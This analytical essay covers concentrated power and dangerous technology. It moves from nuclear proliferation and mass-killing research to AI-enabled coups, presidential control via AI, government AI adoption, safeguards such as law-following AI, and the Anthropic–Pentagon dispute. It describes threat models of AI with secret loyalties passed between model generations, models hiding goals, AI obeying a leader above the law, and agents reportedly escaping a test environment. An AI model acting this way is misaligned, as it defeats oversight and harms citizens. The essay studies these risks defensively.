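A government's structure also seems to affect whether it tries to get a dangerous technology. Earlier studies had mostly found no difference between democracies and dictatorships. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that this comparison obscured the group that mattered, personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the army, the party and the state. Such rulers have more reason to want a nuclear bomb. It can deter foreigners from overthrowing them, and it may let them manage with a weaker conventional army, which is less able to stage a coup. They also have nobody around them who can object that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

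In a draft they circulated, Way and Weeks (2012) measured personalism with eight questions, including whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favour. Personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years according to one list of programmes and 7 percent according to another, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 percent for all other governments. After they controlled for the number of neighbours, military resources and wealth, the odds of pursuit were about five or six times as high under personalist rule. The result held when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

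Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks left some usual controls, such as a history of conflict, out of their main models. If personalist rulers start more conflicts, that history is partly a result of their rule, and controlling for it would distort the estimate. When Way and Weeks added such variables as a check, the association remained.

Statistical studies of proliferation have few cases to work with, because fewer than two dozen countries have ever had a serious nuclear weapons programme. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had called important. He checked whether each one's effect survived changes in the other variables, and whether it helped to predict cases left out when the model was fitted. Few helped to explain the pattern, and even fewer helped to predict it. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation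 Studies?*, agreed that most of the statistical work has this weakness. The ratio of five or six is therefore less secure than its significance tests suggest, though the direction of the effect is plausible.

If the rulers whom the fewest people can stop are the most eager to have a dangerous technology, an estimate of its danger based on the average government will be too low. However, Jacques Hymans showed in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers who bully their scientists and reorganise their laboratories at will tend to run slow, failing nuclear programmes. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi both spent many years trying to get a nuclear weapon and never did.

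### Countries that are becoming democratic

Snyder's theory also implies that a country may be dangerous while it is opening up, because the old groups still hold the army and the ministries but now also have to win votes, and nationalism is an easy way to win them. Edward Mansfield and Snyder tested this in *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995), using records from 1811 to 1980. States that had become more democratic were about two thirds more likely to go to war in the following years than states whose government had not changed. States that jumped from full autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight a war in the next decade as those that stayed autocratic.

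Michael Ward and Kristian Gleditsch reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Democratizing for Peace* (1998). They found that countries roughly halved their risk of war as they became more democratic, but that very rapid or uneven changes, and especially reversals, raised it. Mansfield and Snyder then narrowed their claim in *Electing to Fight* (2005) to transitions that stall halfway in countries with weak institutions.

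In *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (2009), Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson found that the statistical result behind that version depended on a few wars before and during the First World War, mostly connected with the break-up of the Ottoman Empire. Mansfield and Snyder replied that case histories show the same mechanism elsewhere, as when Serbian leaders turned to nationalism around 1990 to survive the end of communist rule. The statistics are too fragile to support a general warning against democratisation, but they fit the suspicion that elections add little safety while the army and police still answer to someone other than the elected government.

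### Mass killing

The evidence against unlimited power is stronger when it comes to governments killing their own people. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities went on to commit genocide or politicide, which is the mass murder of people for their politics. She compared conditions in those countries a year before the killing began with conditions in the countries where it never did.

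Her model told the two groups apart 74 percent of the time using six factors: the scale of the upheaval, an earlier genocide, a ruling ideology that excluded some group, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade, and autocracy. Mass killing was about three and a half times as likely under an autocracy as under a democracy in similar turmoil. The model put the chance of mass killing at about 3 percent for a country with none of the six factors and 90 percent for one with all of them.

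Harff looked only at countries already in crisis, so her figures do not describe ordinary times. Models also usually do better on the cases used to build them than on new ones. The effect of autocracy depends, too, on which events are counted. Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago's *Explaining the Onset of Mass Killing* (2010) compared two lists of events and found that autocracies, especially communist ones, were clearly more prone to mass killing in general, but that the difference was not statistically significant on Harff's narrower list.

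In *To Kill or to Protect* (2008), Michael Colaresi and Sabine Carey studied a question closer to the present one, whether large security forces make genocide more likely. They found that larger forces were associated with a higher risk of mass killing where the head of government faced few limits, but not where limits were strong, and there they seemed to protect people. The finding about strongly limited governments is less certain, because so few of them have committed such crimes that there is little to compare.

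This is close to a direct test of the premise that a powerful tool multiplies whatever its controller intends to do. The same number of police and soldiers was associated with more killing under one kind of government and less under another. This result is also a reason to doubt that every state should have less power, since a government too weak to police its territory cannot protect a minority from a militia.

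### What happens when the ruler dies

Succession is a recurring weak point of unified governments. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the American economist Bryan Caplan observed that no popular revolt brought down Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the other two regimes softened after their leaders died, because the successors were tired of terror or had lost some of their faith. Caplan therefore feared anything that would solve the problem of succession, such as drugs that greatly extend a ruler's life or personality tests that let a regime promote only true believers.

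Caplan feared a world government even more. As long as there are other countries, people under a totalitarian regime can see that life is better elsewhere, and the regime has to keep up with its rivals. He guessed at a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 percent if they merged into one. These are one person's guesses, but the gap between the last two shows how much he counted on division among states to prevent such a government.

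The historical evidence for succession as a safeguard is mixed. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice with little or no relaxation of control. But a regime that survives can still behave much better, as the Soviet Union did when Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners. Under a unified government, the next ruler may be better or worse than the last, and nobody can reject a bad one. A pluralist government changes rulers more often, but most of its checks stay in place when it does.

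### Which divisions help

The number of factions in a government is a poor guide to how safe it is with a dangerous technology. Japan in 1941 had more groups able to obstruct one another than the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev, yet it started a war it could not win. Khrushchev's colleagues dismissed him for lesser gambles.

Division is most useful when it splits the power to approve dangerous uses of the technology. Such uses should require the agreement of people who answer to different supporters, preferably including some who represent those who would be harmed. This protection weakens when veto holders can trade approval of one another's projects, as the Japanese services did. Holding a separate vote on each dangerous project, with its full consequences laid out, makes such trades harder. Giving a veto to a body with no projects of its own, such as a court, also helps.

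Dividing knowledge among independent institutions also helps, because Peng Dehuai and the Japanese planners had the facts but no one independent to take them to. A press, an audit office or an opposition party can spread bad news without having the power to use weapons.

Dividing custody of a powerful technology does harm. The Kwantung Army, Hezbollah and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces each had weapons and a chain of command that the government did not control, and each started or joined a war on its own initiative. For the same reason, running several AI projects instead of one is safer only if none of them can act without outside consent. Hamilton's case for unity holds for custody, because a single chain of command under one identifiable person is easier to watch and to blame.

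Vetoes on ordinary business are the hardest to judge. They may keep the peace between communities that have recently been at war, as in Northern Ireland, but voters may come to believe that only a strongman can get anything done. A country that wants its vetoes on weapons and surveillance to last should probably allow few vetoes on budgets and roads.

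## How AI reduces a leader's need for other people

Even the most unified governments depend on people to carry out orders. Mao needed officials to collect grain, Saddam Hussein needed one set of guards to watch another, and President Yoon needed soldiers who would drag lawmakers out of the legislature. Rulers have to pay, persuade or frighten these people into obeying, and sometimes fail. Drexler predicted in 1986 that machines would let states do without them. Researchers have since considered what that would mean for a faction inside a state, whether it attempts a coup or stays within the law.

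### Three ways to do without cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, argued that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could weaken this protection once it outperforms the best human experts at planning, administration, weapons design and computer security. No AI could do that when the report was written, but it noted that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

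Singular loyalty means that AI systems obey one person or small group ahead of the law. The Forethought researchers did not expect it by default, because there would be pressure to build systems that follow the law. But a president is the lawful commander of the armed forces and can demand, with some justification, that military systems obey presidential orders. Designers must then decide what a system should do when an order may be illegal, or when a president and a court disagree about the law. A very cautious system would refuse too many good orders. In a war scare, a government might deploy military AI before anyone had settled the question.

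An AI system that treats its commander's word as final would not ask what the helicopters over Seoul were for, as Colonel Kim did. Copies of one model would also lack the variety of opinion found among soldiers and officials. In the earlier example, an unlawful order needed the cooperation of eight of ten officials, each with a 60 percent chance of refusing, and they blocked it 99 percent of the time. Ten copies of one model will probably all respond to the order in the same way, so a model with a 60 percent chance of refusing blocks it only 60 percent of the time. If its owner has trained it to comply, it hardly ever blocks the order. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar point about companies. Systems that depend on people are less likely to fail all at once, but three AI developers accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

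An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the army or ministry that bought it while serving someone else. Inspectors and legislators could approve it without knowing whom it obeyed, which would make their consent worthless. The Forethought researchers thought the head of an AI company was best placed to build in such a loyalty, because by then AI might do most of the company's research and few employees would be left to notice. Each generation of systems could then pass the loyalty to the next. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a chosen moment, but the deception is still basic and easy to detect.

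Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. Leaders and their opponents now employ lawyers, strategists and analysts of roughly similar ability, and exclusive access would end that balance. A few people could gain such access if rising costs or automated research left one project far ahead and that project kept its most dangerous systems from the public for safety reasons.

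| | Checks it weakens | What it assumes | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Refusal, resignations, strikes | AI that can replace soldiers or officials, widely deployed in the state | Heads of state and senior commanders |
| Secret loyalty | Inspection and informed consent | Largely automated AI research, hidden goals that pass every test, deployment in the state | Heads of AI companies |
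| Exclusive access | Opponents' ability to compete and to expose wrongdoing | One project with a long lead, but no deployment in the state | Heads of AI companies, and officials who can take control of their systems |

Selectorate theory suggests that a leader who needs fewer supporters can keep more money. In the earlier example, a leader divided $1 billion among 1,000 supporters. If AI did the work of 990 of them, the leader could pay the other ten as much as before and keep $990 million. But the ten might include the engineers who maintain the AI systems, and they would be harder to replace than the officials whose work the AI took over.

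*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that soldiers and officials can abandon or overthrow a leader who dissatisfies them. A ruler might therefore welcome an army of machines, but would still face the guardianship dilemma, because the ruler would have to fear the people who control the machines' software.

### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argued that a president might gain similar control without a coup. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thought existing AI, or AI due within a few years, would be enough. Four of the five mechanisms he described increase what a president can do, and the fifth increases the president's control over how the government does it.

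Rozenshtein thought that judges, who usually defer to presidents, limited them less than the fact that emergencies ended. AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make the threat permanent, and each crisis would leave behind monitoring systems that the government could use in the next one. His account of the courts now looks a little too pessimistic. Four months after he spoke, the Supreme Court ruled against one of his examples, the tariffs President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law.

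Rozenshtein's second mechanism is complete enforcement. Agencies have never had the staff to pursue every offence, so Congress could set harsh penalties and expect officials to overlook minor cases. Suppose a rule carries a $1,000 fine and an agency catches one offender in a hundred. If AI lets the agency catch all of them, total fines rise a hundredfold without any change in the law. Rozenshtein thought a president could defend this as faithful execution of the laws, and that courts might even prefer it because it would treat identical cases alike.

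The Forethought researchers worried more about selective enforcement, in which a leader uses cheap AI labour to apply neglected laws to political opponents. This seems more dangerous than enforcing those laws against everyone, because a president who did that would also fine supporters and would probably lose votes at the next election.

A leader could also use AI for mass persuasion. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, but the cost of writing and delivering messages has so far limited how much of it there is. AI could send each citizen a different message for almost nothing. In AXRP's podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalled a Reddit experiment in which AI-written comments seemed more persuasive than nearly all human ones. The researchers will probably never publish it, because they broke the forum's rules by letting AI pose as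 people. Changing a stranger's mind in a debate is also much easier than drowning out a congressional investigation, especially if the president's opponents have similar tools.

Rozenshtein based his fourth mechanism on an idea from another law professor, Ashley Deeks, who calls secret AI a "double black box". The inner box is the AI, whose designers cannot fully explain why it reached a decision. The outer box is national security secrecy, which keeps legislators, judges and the public from examining the AI. Each box makes the other harder to open, because outside experts who might understand the system have no clearance, and many of the people with clearance lack the expertise.

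The speed of AI adds to the problem. Rozenshtein imagined a foreign system probing the American electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military system detects the probe, selects a counterattack under rules approved in advance, and disables foreign air defences within three minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it later from the news. But power in this example moves to whoever wrote the rules, not to the president, who had no part in the decision. The same happened when Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him.

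### Central control of the bureaucracy

Rozenshtein considered his fifth mechanism the most dramatic. It would put into practice the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. His argument has five steps.

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and the Supreme Court has increasingly accepted that this implies control over the officials who exercise it.
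2. No president can supervise so many employees. They delay, misread instructions or don't know what the president wants.
3. AI can read what they write and sort it by any standard its owner chooses.
4. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts can predict what the president would want, and agencies can check every memo and recommendation against it.
5. The model can also supply an opinion on matters the president has never considered, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. Staff confirm a small sample of its answers with the president and correct the model if it drifts.

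The first step is stronger now than when he spoke, because the Supreme Court has since let the president dismiss members of commissions that Congress meant to be independent. Few people would dispute the second step. Harry Truman joked that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders in the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

Rozenshtein gave a real example of the third step. In January 2025 the Trump administration sent federal employees an email headed "Fork in the Road", offering them a way to resign. By his account, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting office, used Llama 2, an AI model made by Meta, to sort the replies. Employees later had to list what they had done that week, and DOGE used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein reasoned that software able to do this could also look for dissent or disloyalty and read every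 other message on government systems. Federal employees have little legal privacy at work, and Meta could not object because anyone can download and run Llama.

The example doesn't show that AI could reliably judge employees' loyalty. Sorting replies to one email is simple, but judging loyalty from ordinary office messages would produce many mistakes. A system that is wrong about one employee in twenty would misjudge about 95,000 people in a civilian workforce of 1.9 million, though these mistakes might not matter to a leader who only wants employees to be afraid.

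Rozenshtein offered no example of an agency carrying out the last two steps. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had issued guidance on buying AI to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". This suggests interest in shaping how government models behave, but it falls far short of having a model check every memo.

Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation between Rozenshtein and Jack Goldsmith, calls such a model a presidential "oracle". If one existed, someone would have to choose what it learned from and which of its answers the president saw. That person might gain more from the oracle than the president would. They would have the sort of power Edith Wilson had when she decided which papers reached her husband, but over every agency at once.

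Supporters could defend the oracle on democratic grounds, since it would stop officials from frustrating an elected president. Rozenshtein raised this defence to show where the unitary theory leads, and answered that slow and independent officials may help prevent tyranny. The oracle would also weaken the accountability that Hamilton expected from a single executive, because a president could blame the model for an unpopular decision.

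### What government systems do now

American agencies use AI for many tasks, most of them modest. A federal inventory published in April 2026 listed 3,611 uses, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026). In a survey of federal technology executives, 15 percent said their agencies had already introduced AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The tax service uses agents to process requests, but the supplier says the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions.

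Nearly 200 AI agents already run autonomously at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). But Amy Gleason, the administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, said in November that health department employees had no agents, though they could use AI to compare documents, MeriTalk reported in *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*.

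AI is also starting to help choose government employees. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* described a trial in which AI interviews applicants for two-year technology posts. Hiring managers review the recordings and decide whom to hire.

Human review can disappear without anyone deciding to end it. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department official called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts.

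Agencies mostly use AI for surveillance to recognise things. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, mentions facial recognition at airports. Federal and state police use software from Clearview AI, which Rozenshtein says holds more than 60 billion images. He also notes that 20 people using Project Maven, a military system for analysing video, can do work that used to take 2,000.

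A smaller staff is less likely to expose an abuse. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, as in the earlier example, the chance that somebody reveals an abuse that year is about 86 percent with 2,000 analysts and 2 percent with 20. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars, argues that AI systems will not leak unless someone designs them to. It lists scandals, including the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, that came to light only because government insiders spoke up.

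The Pentagon is building more than 300 AI projects. When GAO surveyed officials in charge of ten of them, three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". According to Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), most of the ten projects concern recognising targets, but one is a set of agents for cyber operations and another is a network of agents to help small Marine units that lose contact with headquarters.

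Hegseth also wants a single command for drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that the two people setting it up report directly to Hegseth. Congress must authorise such a command, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come. A command for autonomous weapons is not unusual in itself, since most military commands cover a region or a task such as space operations. But this one would put the forces least able to refuse an order under one headquarters, whose commander the president would nominate.

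Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the Pentagon has also started a trial in which AI helps manage the classification of sensitive information. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) describes officials using AI for their reports to Congress. These tools may save a lot of dull work, but AI might also help decide what stays secret about a programme, including an AI programme, and then help write the report on it for Congress.

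These systems mostly do the work of clerks and analysts, who don't usually prevent coups but have often exposed abuses. None of the systems replaces the people whose refusal stopped the soldiers in Seoul.

### Slow armies, reluctant suppliers and records

Armies and ministries adopt new technology slowly. The LawAI scholars call government adoption of software "famously slow and clumsy". If that continues, legislators will have years to set rules before machines replace soldiers. The Forethought researchers replied that fear of a rival power could speed up adoption. They also argued that a faction would not need the whole army to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stood aside. Current evidence partly supports the Forethought researchers. The new command is still only a plan, but the Pentagon is starting AI projects much faster than it hires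 people to supervise them.

AI also depends on people outside the government who make the chips, run the power stations, repair the machines and supply the models, and any of them might refuse. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the military use its models for tasks involving surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated, according to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*.

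The Pentagon still had access to AI after the refusal. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* reports that it signed agreements with eight leading companies in May for "lawful operational use" on secret networks, and that it now offers staff ChatGPT and Grok. A government that can approach suppliers separately has an advantage, because it needs only one to agree. If each of eight companies independently had a 60 percent chance of refusing an abusive contract, all eight would refuse less than 2 percent of the time. A government also doesn't need any supplier's consent to use a model that anyone can download.

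Electricity workers and mechanics are harder to replace, at least until robots can do their jobs. But software and machines keep working for a while after the people who maintain them go on strike. A strike could make a country difficult to rule for years, but it would take effect too slowly to stop soldiers or machines from closing a parliament in a single night.

AI may be easier to audit than people. An inspector can copy a model and test it with the same unlawful order a thousand times, which nobody can do with a general. Its instructions can also leave a complete record. Davidson accepted that this makes it risky for a company to build secret loyalty into a model, because somebody might keep an old copy and find the loyalty years later with better tests. He thought the executive's route was easier because a president who openly demands obedience leaves no secret loyalty for an auditor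 to find.

Records also help only people who are allowed to read them. Wouter Basson kept the minutes for the committee that was supposed to supervise Project Coast, and a president can classify the logs of a military system. The LawAI scholars added that an AI system could act online without revealing which agency had sent it, or even that it belonged to the government.

### Rivals with AI, and AI that obeys nobody

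Courts, legislators, state governments and opposition parties will also have AI, which they could use to search budgets for hidden programmes, challenge unlawful orders within hours or draft a bill in a day. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why they would not use it to stop a leader who was seizing power. Davidson answered that where a leader has exclusive access, the rivals' systems are weaker. Where the leader relies on singular loyalty, the rivals may have equally good AI but cannot install it in machines that the government owns. Their systems can give advice but have no legal authority or weapons.

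That reply works well for an army of robots but less well for an ordinary bureaucracy, where human employees choose many of their own tools. AI could also have helped South Korea's lawmakers look up the law and find one another on the night of martial law, but it would not have helped them get past a robot guarding the door.

A leader may also be unable to control the AI systems. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because agents may break the law, act against the regime and be impossible to punish. The year's incidents make this easier to believe. LawAI reports that in July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It also reports that three other organisations, including Anthropic and the British government's AI security institute, disclosed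 serious failures of their own around the same time.

Filan hoped that this fear would restrain the heads of AI companies. Someone who had hidden a loyalty in a model would know that hidden goals are possible, and might wonder whether the model had another one. Even a 5 percent chance of losing everything to it should worry a person who already has a comfortable life. Davidson agreed that a leader who knew the AI was unreliable would hesitate to give it an army. But he thought a company might trust its own tests, and that a wrongly confident leader could still take power and then lose it to the AI systems. The fear therefore makes careful people less likely to try, but doesn't protect the public from a reckless leader.

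### Estimates, and the steps behind them

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, and called the number "very made up". The estimate covers the next 30 years, according to the description of another interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025). He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build AI far beyond human ability and that a few people would have great power over it. He suggested a roughly 40 percent chance that one of them would take an egregious step before the world put checks in place, and a roughly 40 percent chance that the attempt would work.

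Multiplying the two gives 16 percent. For the total to be 10 percent, the likelier steps must have a combined probability of about 63 percent. If the uncertain steps each had a 20 percent chance, the total would be 2.5 percent, and if they each had a 60 percent chance, it would be about 23 percent. Davidson wondered whether his figure was too low, because the chance of a coup by a president should perhaps be added to the chance of one by a company. He gave no number for China and Russia but thought the danger there was greater, since their leaders have already removed many of the obstacles.

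Davidson's estimate of a 10 percent risk for the United States over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year if spread evenly. Since 1950 the average country has had roughly a 2 percent chance of a successful coup in any year, about six times as high. Davidson's figure would be low for most of the world but very high for a rich, long-established democracy. The risk would not be spread evenly, however, because most of it depends on AI that no army yet uses.

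Comparing the steps in these arguments is more useful than debating the total risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a fair test for them. Concentrated power does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow, so anyone who predicts one must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available corrections would fail.

The best-supported step in the argument is that AI lets far fewer people do the state's work. Project Maven already shows this for one task, and when fewer people are involved, fewer can leak. The claim that military AI might obey a president over the law has moderate support. Davidson thought such obedience would go against the intention of the American constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it. No court has yet had to decide the question.

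Secret loyalty has the least support. A hidden goal would have to survive tests that nobody has invented yet, pass from one generation of models to the next, and reach military machines that run on many specialised systems from different makers. Davidson raised most of these difficulties himself. Exclusive access is more plausible, but several companies now release models of similar strength, so it depends on one of them gaining a lead that none of them publicly has.

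### Whether democracy depends on needing people

Governments might also treat their citizens worse without any coup, because they would need those citizens less. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Industrial Revolution had rewarded countries whose populations were well educated and free, and that AI seems likely to reverse this.

To test this idea, von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why rulers agreed to share power and found three main reasons. Economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters. Governments needed mass armies, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws passed around the time of major wars. Industry also needed educated workers, who could then bargain for more.

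Democracies tended to do well once established. One study von Knebel cites found that income per person rose by about 20 percent after a country became democratic. Democracies also won more of their wars, perhaps because they chose them more carefully. Von Knebel concludes that automated labour and rising inequality threaten democracy most, while automated armies and easier repression add to the danger. He gives less weight to the popular theory that rulers shared power because they feared an armed public, since countries with many guns are not noticeably more democratic.

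An institution can outlast the conditions that created it. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Germany suspended it in 2011, and neither country took away anyone's vote. But both still needed their people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases show only that democracy can survive the loss of one of the conditions that support it.

Oil states come closer to a test, because their governments can fund themselves with a resource that takes few people to extract. The Forethought researchers used the same comparison and suggested that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens. Most countries that grew rich on oil under autocrats have stayed autocratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. A country may therefore have a better chance of staying democratic if its elections and courts still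 work, and its soldiers are still citizens, when the government stops needing most people's labour.

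## Safeguards for AI in government

Most governments still need people to run them, as Norway's did when it found oil, so they can set rules for AI before it takes over much of that work. The main proposals try to rebuild the checks that would be lost if AI replaced soldiers and officials.

| Safeguard | Older check it replaces | How to verify it | Who could switch it off | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
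| AI that puts the law ahead of orders | Refusal by soldiers and officials | Give copies of the model unlawful orders | Whoever can retrain or replace it | Wrong refusals in an emergency |
| Published rules against helping to seize power | Oaths and consciences | Compare the model's behaviour with the text | The company, or a government that uses another model | Disputes over which power is legitimate |
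| Several suppliers | Differences of opinion among staff | Inspect the software that links the models | The office that buys them | More computing and more refusals |
| Limits on the machines one person commands | An army's need for many officers | Count the machines that answer to each commander | Whoever issues the access keys | A slower response to a large attack |
| Logs and outside audits | Paper files and witnesses | Compare copies in separate places | Officials who can classify logs or dismiss auditors | A new target for spies |
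| AI for legislatures and courts | Expert staff | Check its work against human work | Suppliers, and agencies that control supply | Dependence on AI companies |
| Protected disclosure to Congress | Leaks and resignations | Track what happens to people who report | Agency heads who control the reporting route | Some secrets will escape |

### Law ahead of orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that AI agents in high-stakes work such as government should be loyal to their users only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. Language models can read a statute and the cases about it, so a developer can train one to judge whether an action would probably be illegal. Legal scholars used to imagine that programmers would translate statutes into code, but that would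 not work for a phrase like "unreasonable search". O'Keefe and his colleagues also wanted to place legal duties directly on AI agents, as the law already does with corporations.

Forethought supports the idea but lists open questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should decide that an action probably breaks one. Mistaken refusals will be common even if the model is good. Suppose a military system receives a million orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful. If it refuses 95 percent of the unlawful orders and one in a thousand of the lawful ones, it makes 95 correct refusals and about 1,000 mistaken ones. Commanders would soon treat refusals as malfunctions and ask for a way around them. If they could override the model themselves, it would no longer be a safeguard. Someone outside the chain of command, such as a judge on call, could rule on the refusals, which would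 average about three a day, but not in time for orders that have to take effect in seconds.

Safeguards also depend on whose interpretation of the law a model follows. A model that treated the Justice Department's opinions as binding would have gone along with the warrantless surveillance of 2001. A safer model would rely on statutes and court rulings, and refer the matter to a court if the president's lawyers disagreed with them. Even that model would not stop a faction that changes the law first. When Hungary's ruling party changed the law to force out older judges, a law-following system would have processed their removal.

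Inspectors can test a copy of the model, but they also need to know that the machines in use run the same model. To check this, they can compare digital fingerprints, which are numbers computed from a model's files that change if anyone alters the files. This works only while the inspectors still have access to the machines.

### Rules that companies publish

Anthropic publishes a constitution, a long description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. The January 2026 version includes a short list of things Claude should never do, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. Anthropic reasoned that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone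 is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its late 2025 version lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate, and it rules out uses that erode people's participation in civic life.

Anyone can test a public model against these texts and notice if a company quietly rewrites them. These checks may not work for models that governments use, because Anthropic's constitution covers only its general models, and the company may train specialised ones differently. The Pentagon has used a separate version called Claude Gov. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's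 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

A model may also lack the facts it needs to judge a request. An officer might ask for help securing the entrances to a legislature. In Washington on 6 January 2021, that would have protected lawmakers from a mob, but in Seoul on 3 December 2024, it would have kept them from voting. A model that can't tell these situations apart must either refuse help that an honest government needs or fail as a safeguard by helping to block the vote.

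### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms barred, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

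Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

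Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formalised the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

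Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled on one of the cases on 27 August. Anthropic won four of its five claims. According to Mondaq, it lost the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public and had punished it without a hearing. She also found that the law in question concerned sabotage by an adversary, which nobody had shown. The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that the company had such access. Anthropic cannot see the military's requests or change or shut off a model after delivering it. The suspicion of sabotage also seems inconsistent with an email Michael sent Amodei the day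 after the designation, which said the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

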